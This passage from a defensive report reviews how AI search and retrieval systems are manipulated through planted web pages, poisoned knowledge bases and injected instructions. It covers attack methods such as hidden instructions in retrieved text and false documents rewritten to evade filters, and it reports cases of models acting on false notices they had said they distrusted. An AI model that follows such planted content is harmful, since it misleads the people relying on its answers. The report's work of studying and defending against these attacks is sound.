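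That finding suggests that showing disagreement between sources might help against planted pages, though an inconsistent explanation differs from two websites that contradict each other. An AI search service could put the hospital leaflet's warning next to the forum comment that calls it a myth. But readers might then mistake a settled question for a real medical debate, which could satisfy a manipulator who can't get them to accept the false claim.

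Coaching people to check for themselves had drawbacks in Bink and colleagues' experiment. Participants who used the coaching chatbot spent about three minutes with it on average, and fewer of them opened any search results. Their accuracy was 52.2%, between that of the other two groups. It differed from the links-only group's accuracy by almost 14 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers describe this as matching the links-only group, but a gap that large in a study of this size could easily be real. Some participants said the chatbot made them think, while others found its questions tedious and wanted an answer. Caulfield's suggestion of asking a chatbot for a second look takes much less effort.

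### From ordinary errors to deliberate manipulation

Most of this research concerns errors that nobody planted. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3's own mistakes, and Li and Aral studied how real Google answers were presented. The two experiments with deliberately false answers are closer to manipulation, but the researchers told the AI to give them instead of altering a source and letting the AI find it.

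This difference matters most for how much checking helps. In the video experiment, the assistant gave false answers but the videos were accurate, so watching them protected people. Checking should also help when someone has altered a patient's question but the medical sources are sound. It doesn't help when the source people check is false. The medical search experiment is a better guide to a planted page that competes with genuine ones, because the other results were real. People who opened at least one result answered correctly 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none, though those who opened results may also have been more careful. In a data void, however, the other results may all repeat the planted claim.

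Ordinary errors are sometimes absurd or contradict the rest of the answer, which gives readers a chance to notice them. Someone who plants a claim can test different wordings, add a believable number and pick a subject that readers know little about. The experiments may therefore understate the danger. They may also overstate it, because the volunteers were mostly paid by the task and lost nothing by being wrong, while a person about to spend $5,000 or inject a peptide has more reason to ask someone else first.

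A direct test would put a planted page among real search results, let an ordinary AI search system answer from them, and give people money they lose if they choose badly. Varying whether the answer cites the page, and whether other results contradict it, would show when a citation misleads people and when it helps them. Including many sound answers would also show how much useful advice people reject after a warning.

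## Which safeguards work against which manipulation

The table shows which of the three events, exposure, adoption and action, the evidence covers in each of the eight cases.

| Case | Altered text | Possible manipulator | Events measured | Test setting | Closest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test, 2017 | A sentence added to a paragraph | Anyone who can edit the paragraph | Adoption | Simulation, research systems | Training on varied distracting text |
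| Medical questions | The patient's message | The patient, by accident, or whoever controls the browser | Adoption | Simulated patients, real models | Accurate sources beside the question; a secure device |
| Invented eye disease | Blog posts and preprints | Anyone who can post on a blog or preprint server | Exposure and adoption together | Live chatbots | Declining when one group is the only source |
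| AI search | Web pages and posts | Anyone with a website or an account | Exposure and adoption | Live products | Independent sources; penalties for spam |
| Research agents | Forum comments | Anyone with a forum account | Exposure and adoption | Simulation, freely available agents | Moderation; independent confirmation |
| Scams | Phone numbers and links | Fraudsters, sometimes after hacking a trusted site | Adoption; action in individual cases | Live products | Verified contact records |
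| State propaganda | News stories, or the premise of a question | Governments and their contractors | Exposure and adoption | Live chatbots | Published fact-checks |
| Knowledge bases | Internal documents | Staff, suppliers, editors of copied wikis | Exposure and adoption | Simulation, public text | Control over edits; voting among independent sources |

In most of the newer cases, false text did the most damage when little else in the context contradicted it. Nothing contradicted the invented diseases and contests, and false news stories were less effective once fact-checkers had covered them. The 2017 reading systems, however, failed even though the right answer was in the paragraph.

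The cases differ most in how hard it is to get the manipulated text to the model. Zou and colleagues could add false texts directly to the collection, while Liu and colleagues had to publish on the open web and succeeded far less often. There is little evidence in any of the cases about whether people acted on manipulated answers, and only the scam reports describe people who relied on one.

Most of the manipulations were false statements. Commands mattered mainly in some of the medical tests, where researchers hid instructions in a patient's message. This affects the choice of safeguard, because much of the recent security work on current models concerns commands.

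### Where safeguards act

Google's spam policy and forum moderators act on a page before a search finds it. Filters for research agents and voting among passages act between the search and the answer. Verified contact records replace the model's own choice of a phone number. Each safeguard covers only some cases, since a spam policy doesn't apply to a false file on a company's server, and contact records don't help with questions such as who bombed a monastery.

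Goh and colleagues therefore recommend several independent layers for hospitals, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. The hospital would check the user's identity, screen the input, limit what the model may do and have a person approve high-impact actions. For example, a discharge assistant could draft a change to a patient's medication, but a clinician would have to approve it. Goh and colleagues argue for these layers but report no measurements. The approval step also protects hospital records better than it protects the public, because no clinician checks a chatbot's reply to a patient at home.

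### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the order, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, tool. System instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions come from whoever built the product, and tool messages are whatever a tool returns, such as a web page. If a developer tells the model to tutor students in maths without giving away answers, and a student asks for the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

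In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule more exactly. The model starts with every possible response allowed and works down the ranking of instructions. At each instruction, it keeps only the allowed responses that the instruction also permits. If none would remain, it ignores that instruction.

Taken literally, this rule blocks an inserted instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe with warfarin, and a retrieved page tells AI systems to add a link to a certain shop. No higher instruction forbids the link, so the model would add it. Guo and colleagues also describe tool messages as untrusted. If the model never followed instructions in those messages, it would leave the link out, but it would first have to recognise the text as an instruction.

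GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, was trained on simple tasks, such as including a certain word in every response. Another model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them after testing them on it. A short program checked whether the response followed the higher-ranked instruction.

The average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public set, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Because a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about new ones, the team also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Those who succeeded against a given target shared a bonus, usually $510. The attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked each response,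 the rate fell to 7.1%.

The training slightly reduced quality in ordinary use. GPT-5-Mini's responses beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training. The team also tried simple defences, such as repeating the operator's instruction after the untrusted text, and several helped the original model. With the trained model, small gains in robustness came with a greater loss of ability, and some defences reduced both. Because a defence that helps one model can harm another, an operator who adds defences to a trained model should test the combination.

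Newer models score higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. In a separate test by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's test is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but it measured harmful actions by agents, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments, rather than whether a reader got a false answer.

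These results may not apply to freely downloadable models. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which such models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks prompt injections may never be fully solved, even in its own products.

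### False statements that contain no command

A page that falsely says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin can mislead the model without giving it any instructions. Safeguards that give some instructions priority over others, or that detect commands, can't stop this kind of manipulation.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with the retrieved text and decide whether the text was safe. The question helps because "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk manual but suspicious in a news story. Given pairs of texts that used the same sentence innocently and maliciously, the detector judged both texts in a pair correctly 75% of the time. ProtectAI's public detector, which saw only the text, did so 54% of the time.

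In the main test, Rai's detector caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. But it caught only 2 of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, or 0.7%. The same model had flagged 14.3% of them before its training, so training it to detect commands apparently made it less likely to flag other text. Its detection rate for attacks may also be lower than 99.4% in real use, because one language model wrote both the training and the test material, and nobody adapted the attacks to the detector.

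Command detectors also flag harmless documents. The full set of defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) filtered or scrutinised about 1 in 18 legitimate retrievals. Most of these were texts that contain instructions for good reason, such as technical documentation.

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gives the example of a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This is an attack only if the seller is lying, and an AI agent can't tell that from the wording. It has to look for other evidence, much as a human fact-checker would.

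Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 60 invented scenarios. Each model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user.

| Help given to the model | Misleading documents passed on, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 62–98% |
| A sentence refuting the document | 3–77% |
| A warning about the source | 0–50% |
| Both | 0–32% |

Fake charities got through most often, at a rate of 99.5% when the models had no help, compared with 75% for health documents. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents but none of the ten about charities. Charity fraud may be harder to detect because it often follows a disaster, when people want to give quickly and little reliable information exists. Larger models were not consistently safer, and in the Llama family the smallest model passed on the fewest documents.

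The warnings worked well, but Schlichtkrull had prepared them in advance and they were always correct. Automatic fact-checkers judge only 60–65% of real claims correctly, so a deployed system would sometimes give the model a wrong warning. The test also used only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Adding accurate documents would show how much useful information the warnings make models discard.

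Recognising that a claim is doubtful may not stop a model from acting on it. In the simulated tasks of *Beyond Belief* (2026), models sometimes acted on false notices after stating that they distrusted them. Warning the models beforehand protected them only partly. An operator therefore has to check what the system finally does or recommends, as well as whether it expresses doubt.

### Weighing sources by reliability

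Because a false statement is hard to recognize from its wording, a system can give more weight to publishers with a good record. Google already does something similar by generally presuming that a new page is similar in quality to the other pages on its domain. This is reasonable for most pages, but it could help the fraudsters who put false phone numbers on hacked university sites.

Weighting sources by the standing of their institutions can stop a forger who names a low-standing one. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research rarely adopted false conclusions attributed to such institutions. A more careful forger can name a reputable institution, so the system also has to check that the institution named on a paper really published it.

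Reliability scores put honest publishers without a track record at a disadvantage. A patient group for a rare disease or a local newspaper may be the only accurate source on its subject. Schlichtkrull warns that the scores can also reproduce old prejudices, citing research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women. A system that favoured large English-language outlets could also miss accurate sources in other languages. Caulfield gives the example of a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish.

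A single score per website is too crude. A restaurant's own page is the best source for its opening hours but a poor source on whether it serves the best brunch in Detroit. On a forum, the score should also depend on who wrote the comment, because a stranger's comment can gain credibility from a discussion that has been useful for years.

Operators can test the system with accurate pages from small and new sites to measure how much correct information it discards. If it discards many of these pages, it could instead show their claims with the sources, at least when a mistake would do little harm.

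### Declining to answer

When no source is good enough, a system can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

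A high guessing rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because the rate leaves out questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving about 6 wrong answers and declining 4 times. Another answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. It also gives about 6 wrong answers, but it declines 44 times, so it is much less useful despite its much better rate.

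The rate also doesn't show how a model would respond to a planted page. A model may decline to describe bixonimania from memory but describe it confidently after a search returns a fake paper. To protect against data voids, the operator needs a rule about evidence, such as having the model decline to answer when every page that supports a claim traces back to one unknown author.

A system that refuses too often is less helpful, and someone who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. Guo and colleagues included training tasks that look forbidden but are harmless, such as a request for a password that the operator has declared not confidential. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

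A system can often give part of an answer instead of refusing. Zhu and colleagues told their research agents to qualify or leave out claims that rested only on weak, outdated or conflicting evidence. For the man with the bad back, a partial answer would be more useful than a refusal and safer than a guess. The system could give the hospital's warning, leave out the forum comment and suggest calling a pharmacist.

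### Testing before and after release

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers staff questions from its treatment guidelines. It collects 200 real questions from staff, 40 of them about drug doses. Goh and colleagues recommend using local cases, such as ones that reflect a department's usual mix of patients.

Testers ask each question twice, once with the genuine documents and once with a false document added. They run this test first without a filter, then with one, and finally with the false documents rewritten to get past the filter. The invented results below show why they need all three rounds.

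| Result | No filter | Filter | Filter, rewritten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with genuine documents | 180 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Of these, false after manipulation | 72 (40%) | 17 (10%) | 51 (30%) |
| Dangerous doses among the false answers | 12 | 8 | 12 |

With the original false documents, the filter appears to reduce the attack success rate by three-quarters, but much of that reduction disappears when the manipulator adapts. The number of dangerous doses falls only from 12 to 8 with the filter, then returns to 12 after the manipulator adapts. Counting all false answers equally would hide this result, which is the most important one. The filter also loses 10 correct answers when nobody is attacking, which would be about 50 a day at 1,000 similar questions a day.

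The hospital might do better to take doses from a table that its pharmacists maintain, then decide whether the filter is worth using for the other questions. It would have to test the new version too. Even if none of the 40 dose questions produced a dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%. Kumar and colleagues similarly caution that, although none of the attacks they tested succeeded, this result is not a guarantee.

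Testers also need time and a reason to try hard. Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack their finished system, and the attacker's success rate started low but gradually rose. Checking the system's responses with a second model slowed the attacker considerably. A hospital probably can't train an attacking model, but it can explain the filter to a few employees and pay them for every dangerous answer they get the system to give.

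Systems that search the web are harder to test for exposure to manipulation, because planting realistic false pages could mislead the public. Operators can instead alter the search results privately, as Zhang's team did, or publish pages about a harmless invented subject, as Liu's team did.

The hospital should repeat the tests after release whenever it changes the model, the search method or the documents. It also needs a way for staff to report wrong answers and someone with the authority to correct the documents. Google accepts spam reports from the public and lets owners of penalised sites ask it to reconsider, but neither process informs people who have already received a false answer. If the hospital records which passages the model used for each answer, it can find every answer that drew on the false document and contact the staff who asked. It should then ask the original question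 again, because a stored copy of the document may still be in use.

### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their output by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered model components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

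These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

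A general chatbot or AI search service does not become high-risk just because people ask it about medicines or bank logins, so Article 15 would probably not cover most of the eight cases. It is also unclear how the article would apply to a planted web page, because a person who comments on a public forum is authorised to post there, and a page that a system looks up is not training data. A regulator could still treat the page as an input designed to cause a mistake. The article sets no maximum failure rate and leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to later standards and case-by-case judgment.

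The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. It also describes possible defences and their limits. The taxonomy gives developers, testers and buyers a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and requires no particular test or result.

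NIST's categories can also mislead buyers. NIST discusses the poisoning of RAG knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection and uses PoisonedRAG as an example, although PoisonedRAG's texts contain no commands. A hospital that bought a detector for "prompt injection" might therefore assume that it also caught false statements, which Rai's detector almost always missed. The hospital would have to ask the seller for results on false statements and decide how many dangerous doses it would accept in a test of 40 questions.
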